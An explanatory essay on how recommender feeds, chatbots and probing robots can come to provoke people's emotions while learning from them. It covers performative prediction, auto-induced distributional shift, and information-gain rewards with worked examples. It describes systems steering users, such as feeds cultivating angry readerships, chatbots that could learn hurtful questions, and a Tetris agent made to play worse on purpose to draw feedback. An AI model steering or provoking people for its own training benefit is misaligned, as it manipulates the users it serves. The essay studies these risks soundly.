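# When learning systems gain from provoking the emotions they learn from

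## How a learner can change the people it learns from

Many machine-learning systems learn from the people who use them. A recommender system, the software that picks which posts, videos or songs a person sees, learns from clicks and viewing time. Some chatbots learn from users' replies, and some experimental agents learn from a trainer's facial expressions. These systems also influence the same people, so they help cause the reactions that become their training data. If a strong emotional reaction helps training more than a mild one, a system may come to provoke emotion without anyone intending it.

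A social media feed shows the loop in its simplest form. The feed shows a reader an enraging post, and she writes an angry reply. The platform logs the reply, and its engineers train the next ranking model on that log. The new model predicts more replies to similar posts and ranks those posts higher, so more readers see them and reply. This can happen without anyone preferring anger, because the log records that she replied but not why.

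Real feeds have these parts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public document updated in June 2026, describes a system that gathers posts from the friends, Pages and groups a user follows, cuts them down to about 500, predicts how the user will respond to each, and ranks them by a score. The predictions draw on past behaviour, such as the time the user spent on status updates in the last 14 days. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* lists a prediction of how likely a viewer is to add a reaction to a video, based partly on how many "Haha" reactions the video already has. The two documents show that the predictions use reactions, but not that the ranking favours anger.

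Psychologists often place feelings on two scales, in what they call the circumplex model. Valence runs from displeasure to pleasure, and arousal runs from low to high activation. Excitement and anxiety are both high in arousal, as *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* explains, while contentment and sadness are both low. Anger and delight differ greatly in valence but are similar in arousal, and a system that only counts replies cannot distinguish them.

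Engagement means measured use of a system, such as clicks, replies, viewing time, session length and return visits. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) write in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that platforms choose these behaviours because they expect them to track value to the user, the platform or another party. The behaviours track value only loosely. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user might reply to an item out of anger at it. Reward is the number that a training process is designed to maximise, and it may or may not be a measure of engagement.

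Implicit feedback is a training signal that engineers take from people's behaviour, without asking them to rate anything. It is attractive because, according to Stray and colleagues, behavioural data are many orders of magnitude more plentiful than the data surveys or paid raters can supply. But according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional responses, so algorithms learn how people react more than what they would choose on reflection.

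Chatbots can learn in the same way. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a language model on users' follow-up messages. Their method shows the model the user's next message and checks which words of the original answer become more or less likely. It then trains the model in that direction, without ratings. Their main training data came from logged conversations with other models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes that a deployed model keep updating on its own conversations.

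### Four ways a strong reaction can pay

A learner can change people most directly when their reactions count as its reward. Many recommenders score an item using a weighted combination of the predicted chances of several responses, along with other signals such as the source's credibility. If the score gives weight to replies, an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one.

A reaction can also benefit a learning system by giving it more data. In one collection of roughly 20,000 conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, about 6,000 ended after a single answer, so their method could not learn from them. A system that kept those users talking would have had more to learn from. It might do this by behaving badly. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment whose designers made an agent perform worse whenever its human trainer's feedback slowed.

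Some reactions may also be more informative than others. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a planner that favours actions likely to change the robot's beliefs about a person's goal the most. The size of this change is called information gain. Emotion plays no part in that planner, but it would matter if an upset person's response distinguished between possible goals better than a calm person's did.

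Lastly, emotion may make people easier to predict. Suppose engineers score a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by modelling its readers better. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that it can also do so by changing its readership until prediction is easier. If partisans click on every story that outrages them and moderates click erratically, the recommender will score higher with an audience of partisans.

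These benefits can conflict. An agent that makes mistakes on purpose to draw comments performs worse while it does so. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example in which a robot already knows which action will bring the best available reward, but a planner that scores actions by information gain still has a reason to try the other one. Predictability and information can conflict too. If a reader is certain to react angrily to a given post, her reaction is very easy to predict and so teaches the model nothing. Provoking her is then no use to a learner that needs information, though it still helps one that benefits from easy predictions. The claim that a learner benefits from provoking emotion is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies the benefit.

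### Learning and steering

The standard mathematics for this kind of loop is called performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is later judged and trained on. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) write θ for the parameters that define a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. In the feed, θ defines the ranking model, and D(θ) describes who turns up and how they react under that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

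A model's risk is its average error, or loss, on some distribution. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A performatively stable model is the best available fit to the data it causes, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with each model's risk measured on the data that model causes. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model even though another model might do better.

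Perdomo and colleagues use a coin flip to show that a stable model may not minimise the performative risk. A feature x is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's tilt without the model's influence, θ is the tilt the model predicts, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and its loss is the squared error. On the data that a model θ causes, the best-fitting tilt is μ + εθ. The model is stable when this equals θ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε). Minimising the performative risk instead gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

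Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Without any influence from the model, the coin would land heads 70% of the time when x is +1. The stable model, with θ = 0.25, predicts 75%, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model, with θ of about 0.33, predicts 83%, but heads come up only about 77% of the time. Despite being badly calibrated, the optimal model has a lower average loss (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If heads stands for an angry reply, a model that overstated how angry some posts make people would beat an accurate one, provided that the overstatement itself made them angrier.

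Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the point in general form. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the candidate's loss on current data, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in loss caused by moving the data, and lowering it is steering, which means improving a score by changing people rather than by learning to predict them as they are. In the coin example, with the stable model in use, the exaggerating model has a loss of 0.194 on current data, which is worse than the stable model's. Steering then lowers that loss by 0.011, which is more than the gap between the two models.

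Plain retraining would never arrive at the exaggerating model, because each round fits data that already exist. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing every candidate on the data that candidate would cause. A process that deploys several models and keeps the best scorer makes a small version of that comparison, so it can select for models that steer people, which plain retraining does not do.

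Retraining may still do harm. The stable model moved the coin from 70% heads to 75%. As Hardt (2026) summarises in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, retraining settles at such a stable point when a model's influence on its data is small. By then, the model may still have changed the people it learns from.

### Who turns up, and what they respond to

D(θ) can change in more than one way. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's data that the learner's own behaviour causes. They distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, which for a feed means a change in who uses it. Their example is a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates. The outlet's figures can improve without anyone's opinions changing. In concept shift, the same input leads to a different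 response, which for a feed means that a given user comes to react to different things. For instance, exposure to a false news story can make the story seem more accurate, and presumably more interesting, the next time.

The two forms require different evidence. If a platform's average user has become angrier, the platform may have angered its users or lost its calm ones, and the average alone does not show which. Events outside the platform may also have made people angrier. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls such shifts exogenous. Only a comparison with people whom the system did not reach, or reached differently, can rule them out.

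Auto-induced shift is not bad in itself. A collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts, and so changes its own data as its designers hoped. Krueger and colleagues object to the news recommender because it changed who its readers were, when its designers wanted better predictions of existing readers' interests.

### When a learner finds the incentive

A learner will not necessarily adopt a behaviour that would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues divide the question of whether it will into stages. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually carries out the behaviour.

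If the feed scores better with an enraged readership than with a calm one, there is an incentive to enrage readers. Suppose the feed uses a myopic learner, one that trains only on the immediate result of each action. It gets credit for the replies a post draws today, but not for the state in which the post leaves readers tomorrow. It can therefore learn which posts get replies, but the incentive to cultivate an angry readership stays hidden from it. Adding an outer loop, a process that compares trained versions of the system and keeps the better ones, can reveal that incentive because the comparison includes the later effects. Even then, the feed may not pursue it, because working out which posts will drive moderates away may be too hard, or another way to improve the score may be easier.

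If a feed does not provoke its users, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or it may not have trained for long enough, and its behaviour alone may not show which. It is as easy to misread a feed that does provoke them, since a system can stir people up with no incentive to do so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) warn in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that even myopic recommenders can influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

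### Three claims to keep apart

The cases that follow face three claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

The weakest claim is that a learning system has an incentive to provoke people, because a strong reaction raises its reward, adds data, carries more information or makes prediction easier. Researchers can support this claim by measuring how people respond, without examining how the system trains.

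The next claim is that the system learned to provoke. Evidence for this has to concern training, such as a comparison of the same system before and after training, or of two systems trained on different signals. An angry feed is not enough, because engineers may have written a bonus for strong reactions into the scoring formula by hand, or users may have been posting angrier things.

The last claim is that the system learned to provoke because the emotion improved its training data. Suppose a chatbot starts insulting people, and the insults bring long replies. If long replies are rewarded, the reward explains the insults, and the extra training text is a by-product. To show that the data mattered, an experimenter would have to hold the reward fixed, vary only whether the reactions enter later training, and find that the provocation changes as a result. The claim also needs a mechanism, because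 better data help only future versions of a model. The training process must somehow favour the behaviour that produced the data, whether through an explicit bonus for information, a reward that counts effects far enough in the future, or an outer loop that keeps whichever version ends up best trained.

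## Cars and chatbots that provoke a reaction to learn from it

Some robots provoke people in order to learn from the reaction, because their designers programmed them to. The standard example is a self-driving car in a simulator, described in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). The car needs to change lanes, and it is unclear whether the driver in the next lane will make room. The car could keep its distance and watch her, but the planner built for the study makes it edge towards her lane to test how she responds.

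The planner treats the driver's state of mind as a hidden quantity φ, which in their tests had two possible values, attentive and distracted. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each value. When the driver acts, the planner multiplies each probability by how likely that kind of driver was to act that way, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The entropy of the belief, H(b), measures how uncertain it is. Entropy is highest when the two values are equally likely, and zero when one of them is certain. The planner's reward at each step is

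r = H(b before) − H(b after) + λ · r_goal

The drop in entropy is the information gained about the driver in that step. The term r_goal is the car's ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much that reward counts. The researchers chose λ by experiment.

To use this formula, the planner has to predict how drivers will react. It assumes that drivers act to maximise their own reward, which the researchers estimated from driving in a simulator, and that distracted drivers put less weight on avoiding collisions. For each manoeuvre it considers, the planner works out how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would react, and how much seeing the reaction would reduce its uncertainty about which kind of driver it faces. If both kinds would react in the same way, the manoeuvre yields no information, however strong the reaction. The planner carries out the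 start of the best manoeuvre and then plans again.

Sadigh and colleagues compared this planner with a passive one in three road scenes. The passive planner drove normally and updated its estimate of whether the other driver was attentive from what it observed. Its car stayed in its lane, kept a steady speed and waited at the intersection, while the probing car nudged into the other driver's lane, braked in front of her and inched into the intersection. With simulated drivers who behaved exactly as the planner assumed, the probing planner's estimate was more accurate in every scene. The passive planner sometimes misclassified distracted drivers as attentive, or the reverse.

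Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove the same scenes with a steering wheel and pedals, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. Probing again did better, raising the probability of "attentive" for attentive drivers and lowering it for distracted ones. Averaged over both planners, that probability was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted drivers. The planners could therefore distinguish the two groups, but these averages don't measure how much probing added. The probing car also backed off when the driver was distracted, by returning to its own lane, braking less hard, or reversing to make space.

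Provoking people can yield information about them, at least in a small study. A car that brakes for no visible reason probably annoys the driver behind, but the study did not measure emotion. Sadigh and colleagues say they also did not test whether people would accept such probing. The car's designers put the reward for information into the formula, so the car did not learn to provoke.

### Later probes, rough and gentle

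A car that only watches the driver behind it may infer that she wants to go as fast as she is going, when in fact the car is holding her up. Probing can correct this error. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated this case with a driver whose preferred speed was 25 metres per second. Both cars started at 20. Their car alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, and chose the probes expected to change its current belief most. After 50 seconds its best estimate of her preferred speed was 23.56, while a car that only watched had settled on 19.86. The probing car then used what it had learned by disturbing her to influence her driving. If she wanted to go faster than a cutoff such as 23, it slowed down and blocked her so that she would move to the fast lane.

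*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended probing to crowds. A robot moves among walking people to trigger reactions, and estimates each person's personality from how they walk. In simulation, this cut the error in the estimates by 29.2% and the uncertainty by 79.9% compared with passive observation. The researchers had to make the robot less aggressive to keep people comfortable, which suggests that a robot seeking only information would have been more aggressive than people like. Their model assumes that emotions stay stable during the short encounter. If the robot irritated someone, the model would have to treat her irritation as part of her personality.

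A robot can learn a person's goal without upsetting them, by arranging an ordinary choice at the right time. The planner in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* looks for moments when people with different goals would have to do different things next. In one example, a person and a robot have gathered ingredients that could become a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients, which leaves the person to decide where the kale goes. Whether she puts it in the bowl or the pan shows whether she is making a salad or a stew. In the same task, a method that followed the approach of Sadigh and colleagues and mainly maximised information took many actions that did not fit the person's goal.

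### Chatbots that try to find things out

Conversation offers another way to probe people. Zemlyanskiy and Sha (2018), in *Aiming to Know You Better Perhaps Makes Me a More Engaging Dialogue Partner*, built a chatbot that chooses its replies by how much they should reveal about the other person. They describe a person by a set of facts F, such as "I was born in Russia" or "I like to swim". The score for a conversation h is the drop in uncertainty about those facts:

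DiscoveryScore = H(F) − H(F given h)

Before each turn the chatbot drafts 100 replies. For each draft it simulates ten exchanges with a second chatbot that stands in for the human, and it sends the reply with the highest expected score. Zemlyanskiy and Sha did not train the chatbot on this score, so it only picked among replies it could already produce and could not learn a habit of provoking people.

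About 200 crowdworkers, each playing an assigned character, talked to the chatbots and rated how engaging they were from 1 to 5. Choosing replies by DiscoveryScore raised the strongest model's average rating from 3.73 to 4.27, and it improved the two weaker models' ratings too. Many raters remarked that the chatbot seemed interested in them. Conversations rated 5 had an average DiscoveryScore of 3.20, against 2.58 for those rated 1. But scores varied widely among conversations with the same rating (standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.0), so a single score doesn't reliably indicate how engaging a conversation was.

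The most revealing messages in a separate test were small talk, such as "What do you do for fun?" The question "How come you were rejected?" is far more likely to hurt, but it was among the messages that revealed nothing, because the answer would not help identify any of the facts on the list. A chatbot that needed to learn what upsets people might well do better with the painful question. How much a system learns from a provocation therefore depends on what it is trying to find out.

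*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) goes further by rewarding a model during training for learning about its user. In one sample lesson, a teaching chatbot starts by asking how the student learns best. The student likes stories and games, so the chatbot proposes one story after another. This approach is friendly, but a reward for information does not by itself penalise upsetting questions, so a model trained only on that reward could learn to ask them if they revealed more about the user.

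### How much a reaction can tell

The simplest reaction is a yes or no: the user replies or does not. If she replies with probability p, her reaction carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Suppose a mild post draws a reply 2% of the time. The reaction then carries 0.14 bits, because silence is nearly certain. A more provocative post that draws a reply half the time yields a full bit, about seven times as much. If the platform finds a post so enraging that she replies 99% of the time, the figure falls to 0.08 bits. A learner that needs information would stop provoking her at around the halfway point.

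A learner that benefits from easy predictions does better when H(p) is low. If engineers score its forecasts with the usual logarithmic loss, H(p) is the lowest average loss it can reach. The furious reader, who replies 99% of the time, is the easiest to predict, but the calm reader, who replies 2% of the time, is almost as easy. The learner therefore gains little from enraging a reader who hardly ever replies, and much more from making an erratic reader consistent, whether she ends up angry or indifferent.

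A person's reaction can be hard to predict yet reveal little about them, so a stronger provocation helps only if different kinds of people react to it differently. Suppose half of all drivers are attentive, and a car tests them with a gentle nudge that makes 55% of attentive drivers and 45% of distracted drivers brake. Half of all drivers brake, so each reaction carries one bit of information, but less than 0.01 of that bit is about attentiveness. If a sharper nudge makes 90% of attentive drivers and only 10% of distracted ones brake, the reaction still carries one bit, but 0.53 of it is about attentiveness. If a manoeuvre is so alarming that 99% of both groups brake, the reaction reveals nothing about which group a driver belongs to.

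### How much a reaction can teach

Most chatbots do not keep an explicit belief about the user. Training adjusts them by policy gradient, a method that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. Take a model that chooses between two replies with rewards r₁ and r₂, and let p now be the probability that it chooses the first reply. In a softmax choice, p depends on the difference z between two internal scores, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂, and its slope with respect to z is

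p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

When the model picks each reply half the time, a reward gap of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.025 and a gap of 1 gives 0.25. The model therefore learns a reply ten times faster at first if the reaction it provokes makes the gap ten times larger. But to learn the reply quickly, the model must already produce it now and then. If it picks the provocative reply only 2% of the time, even a gap of 1 gives a slope of about 0.02.

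The sign of the slope matters as much as its size. If the provocative reply makes users so angry that its reward is −1, while the calm reply earns 0, the slope has the same size but points away from provocation, so a strong reaction can teach the system to avoid the reply that caused it.

Group-relative training, a common way to train language models, depends on differences even more directly. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the method scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, usually divided by the spread of rewards within the group. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that with yes-or-no rewards, a group whose answers all succeed or all fail gives no gradient from the reward. If each of eight answers succeeds with probability p, the chance that the group contains both outcomes is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 15% when p is 0.02, 99% when p is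 0.5 and 8% when p is 0.99. When the method divides by the spread, doubling every reward changes nothing, so a stronger reaction helps only if it makes the answers differ where they did not before.

Among groups of answers that contain both successes and failures, a model can learn most from those split evenly. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards within the group, so the maximum for a group with one success in eight is about two thirds of the maximum for an even split. These calculations apply to prompts that a model can answer repeatedly. A live user normally sees only one answer, so engineers who wanted to train on human reactions in this way would first need a model to predict those reactions.

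A reward model is a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores a language model's answers during training. Engineers usually judge reward models by how often they rank answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that this can be misleading, because a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give them nearly equal scores. They define reward variance as the spread of scores across the answers the language model is likely to give. They prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, and this limit grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the limit.

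Their experiments support this. They trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters with several reward models, all on the same scale, and used another high-quality reward model as the true measure of quality. One reward model ranked answers perfectly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for less accurate ones. The language model improved much more slowly when trained with it. After one pass through the data, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality.

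Faster learning did not always lead to higher true quality. When a language model trained long enough on a less accurate reward model, its true quality levelled off and could fall, because it had started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In another test, a publicly available reward model spread its scores more widely than the other reward models did for every language model. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching rise in true quality. Users' anger could be a similar signal if it sharply separates a chatbot's answers for reasons unrelated to their quality. If users are equally angry at every answer, their anger adds no variance.

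### Why a larger gradient is not an incentive

A large gradient makes a model learn faster from what has happened, but ordinary gradient descent favours actions for the reward they earned, not for the gradients they will produce. A chatbot therefore won't necessarily learn to provoke people just because their reactions make its training more efficient.

Suppose reply A always gets a lukewarm response worth 0.5. Reply B delights half the users, whose response is worth 1, and infuriates the other half, whose response is worth 0. The reaction to B carries one bit of information and the reaction to A carries none. But both replies average 0.5, so the slope p(1 − p)(0.5 − 0.5) is zero. Individual updates push the model towards B after a delighted response and away from it after a furious one, but they cancel on average, so training does not favour B even though its reactions are more informative.

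An exploration bonus, which is extra reward for information, would change this. If each bit were worth 0.1, reply B would earn 0.6 on average, and a model that chose evenly between the replies would have a slope of 0.025 towards B. Sadigh and colleagues' planner includes such a bonus. A bonus for unpredictable reactions would favour B even if delight and fury were pure chance, but a bonus for learning about the user would favour B only if her reaction revealed something lasting about her.

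A learner that plans far enough ahead to use information can also have a reason to seek it without a bonus. If a car can merge sooner once it knows a human driver's habits, it has a reason to test her even if its only reward is for driving well. Sadigh and colleagues note that an exact solution to their planning problem would balance gathering information against driving well without a bonus. They added one because nobody can compute that solution efficiently. A chatbot trained on the reward from a whole conversation could have the same incentive to ask an awkward question early.

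Active query selection also makes information a goal, by picking the questions that should teach the learner most. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when a robot asks a user to rank examples of its behaviour. A rule that maximises information picks examples that score about equally under the robot's current estimate, since the user's ranking will break the tie. Because the rule prioritises uncertainty over quality, the user keeps seeing behaviour that seems no better than before, even as the estimate improves. This could easily frustrate her, although the rule doesn't take her frustration into account.

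Engineers apply similar rules when they train models to reason. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time. *MMR1* (2025) favours prompts whose rewards vary, and proves that the expected improvement has a lower bound proportional to that variance. In both, the training pipeline, rather than the model, selects the informative data. If engineers used the same rule to choose what to show people, it would favour content that draws mixed reactions, even if the model had not learned to write such content.

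An outer loop, such as population-based training, could also favour provocation as a source of data, but only if each version of the model trains on the reactions it caused. If all versions train on one shared log, a version that provokes users improves the other versions' data as much as its own, so it gains no advantage.

People can also program the behaviour by hand, as they did for the agent that got worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had people train that agent to play the puzzle game Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. When feedback slowed, a fixed rule made the agent choose moves that it rated below its best. Trainers gave more feedback overall, so the agent had more examples to learn from, but the effect on how well it learned to play was unclear. The experiment shows that misbehaviour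 can produce data, but the agent did not discover this itself, and the results do not establish that the extra data was worth the bad moves.

### Does emotion make better data?

High arousal may make people's reactions less informative. Suppose the sharp nudge in the driving example upset people enough to make them erratic, so that 70% of attentive drivers braked instead of 90%, and 30% of distracted drivers braked instead of 10%. The car would then get only 0.12 bits of information about a driver's attentiveness, down from 0.53.

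It can also be hard to tell what caused an emotional reaction. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from a conversation and a chatbot's latest message whether the user's next message would express anger or disgust. Their classifier was right only about 55% of the time, and they dropped the signal. Perhaps the anger had causes outside the conversation, or the software that labelled emotions made too many mistakes. Either way, the signal would have been a poor guide to which messages the model should change. Anger that lasts makes the cause even harder to identify. In the Tetris experiment, the agent applied each key press to the piece it had just placed, so a trainer still angry about an earlier piece would have punished the wrong move.

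Provocation may even change the trait the learner is trying to measure. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays fixed but acknowledge that a defensive driver might turn aggressive when the car probes her. Questions can do this too. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the road. She glances up and says she is ready. She may have understood the situation, or she may only have done as the car asked. Feng lists separating revealed from induced behaviour as an open problem.

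Emotional reactions are clearly valuable data for a system that has to recognise emotion. *RFM-HRI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers arranged for a robotic hospital cart to fail while people were using it to find items. The researchers didn't warn participants that it might fail, and afterwards asked them what they had felt. The researchers provoked these reactions to build a dataset, and the robot did not choose when to fail.

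No experiment appears to have separated the value of an emotional reaction as information from its value as reward, though one could be easy to miss because it would fall between several fields. The closest experiment is *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, in which 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario while cameras recorded their faces. The agent learned only from key presses, but the researchers told some trainers that their facial expressions would also train it. Those trainers exaggerated their expressions, and a model could then predict more accurately from their faces whether they were pressing the key for approval or disapproval. Competition between trainers in the same room improved accuracy further.

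The study kept the reward, which came from key presses, separate from the extra information, which came from faces. But it varied how openly people showed their feelings, not how strongly they felt them, and the agent had no way to provoke clearer expressions. The researchers got clearer expressions by telling people that their faces would count.

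## A watch-time predictor retrained on the viewing it causes

The self-driving car in the previous section provoked drivers because its designers rewarded it for information. A video feed can come to favour provocative videos without that reward. A platform might use a model to predict how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so the predictions affect how much people watch, and engineers regularly retrain the model on that viewing. They want accurate predictions, and nobody has asked the model to influence viewers.

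### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues worked out how weak a model's influence on its data must be to guarantee that retraining settles. Let θ(t) be the model in use in round t. The next model is the one with the lowest loss on the data that θ(t) causes:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(t)))

The result depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes: if two models differ by a distance r, the distributions they cause differ by at most εr. (The theorem measures this with the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of probability into another.) The curvature γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

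ε < γ/β

If two models differ by r, their data differ by at most εr, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεr. A change in slope moves the lowest point of a sharply curved loss only a little, so after retraining the two models differ by at most (εβ/γ)r. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings them closer together. In the earlier coin example, retraining turns θ into 0.2 + 0.2θ, so a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25.

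Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their simplest case, the outcome jumps when the prediction crosses ½. Suppose a platform puts a warning label on a post whenever its model predicts at least a 50% chance of anger, and the post angers everyone unless it has the label, which prevents all anger. If the model predicts anger, the label goes up, nobody gets angry, and the next model predicts calm. The label then comes down, readers get angry, and the model after that predicts anger again, so retraining alternates between the two predictions forever.

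*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common wherever people act on a prediction once it passes a cutoff. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence "patently false in practice". Strong influence also makes stable models harder to find by other methods. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the general problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when influence is only slightly past the threshold. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

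### Viewing that depends on its own prediction

Hardt studied what retraining does when a model's influence is strong, with watch time as the example. If the current model predicts f minutes for a video, people watch it on average for

s + b·f

minutes. The stable part s does not depend on the prediction. The feedback b is the extra viewing that each predicted minute causes, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Each video can have its own s and b.

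The engineers choose the next prediction to minimise the average of (prediction − viewing)² + δ·(prediction)². The second term penalises large predictions, and δ sets how heavily. Write m for the average viewing, s + b·f(t). At the best prediction f the slope of this loss is zero, so 2(f − m) + 2δf = 0, which gives f = m/(1 + δ). The update is therefore

f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t))/(1 + δ)

The prediction stops changing when f(t+1) equals f(t), which happens at

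f = s/(1 + δ − b)

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by b/(1 + δ), so the prediction converges from any starting point if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Without a penalty, the upper limit is 1. In that case, the prediction grows by s every round if b is exactly 1. If b is larger, the growth accelerates until the formula stops being realistic, because viewers have only 24 hours in a day.

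The feed can change which videos people watch without affecting this result, because the model fits each video separately. But the result holds only if every video keeps some viewers, since a video the feed never shows produces no data to correct its prediction.

### A provocative video and a calm one

Suppose a provocative video and a calm one have the same stable appeal, s = 1, but viewers respond more strongly to promotion of the provocative one, with b = 0.8 against 0.2. This link between provocation and b is an assumption. It would hold if people seldom looked for enraging videos but found them hard to resist when the feed put them on top, but not if people quickly scrolled past them. If the two values of b were swapped, retraining would favour the calm video by the same margin.

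Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes for the provocative video and 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 minutes for the calm one. The table shows how both predictions change from a starting value of zero, with no penalty and with δ = 1.

| Retrainings | Provocative, δ = 0 | Calm, δ = 0 | Provocative, δ = 1 | Calm, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
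| 3 | 2.44 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Settled | 5.00 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

After the first retraining, there is no difference between the videos. After the second, the provocative one leads by a ratio of only 1.5, so a trial that stopped there would badly underestimate the final ratio of 4. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large platform might deploy a new model a few dozen times a year. At 24 rounds a year, the provocative video's prediction would reach 4.98 within the year.

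The settled predictions are correct on average, since people do watch the provocative video for 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 minutes. They would be just as correct if both videos had a b of 0.2. If viewing times vary equally around their averages, promoting the provocative video makes the model no more accurate, so its loss does not reward this. The provocative video rises because each model fits the viewing that the previous one caused.

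If the feed predicts clicks or replies instead of minutes, provocation can also make people more predictable. Hardt shows that the same update, without the penalty, applies to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a reply to the chance of none. With the same numbers, both posts start with a 73% chance of a reply. The calm post settles at 78% and the provocative one at 99.3%, so its readers' reactions become almost certain. As with the coin, retraining changes the outcome being predicted, but the training objective doesn't reward that change.

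Competition for space in the feed could widen the gap. So far, each video's viewing has depended only on its own prediction, but Hardt's general version lets one video's prediction affect another's viewing. Suppose each predicted minute for one video takes 0.1 minutes of viewing from the other. The predictions then settle at 4.67 and 0.67, a ratio of 7. The calm video hasn't changed, but its prediction is now below its stable appeal of 1.

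### The penalty as a brake

Engineers usually add a penalty like δ, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. In Hardt's analysis it also weakens feedback, because it shrinks each prediction before the prediction can influence viewing. With δ = 1, the predictions for the two videos settle at 1/(2 − 0.8) = 0.83 and 1/(2 − 0.2) = 0.56, so their ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. For any δ the ratio is (0.8 + δ)/(0.2 + δ), so a penalty of 3 would lower it to 1.19, but no penalty would lower it to 1.

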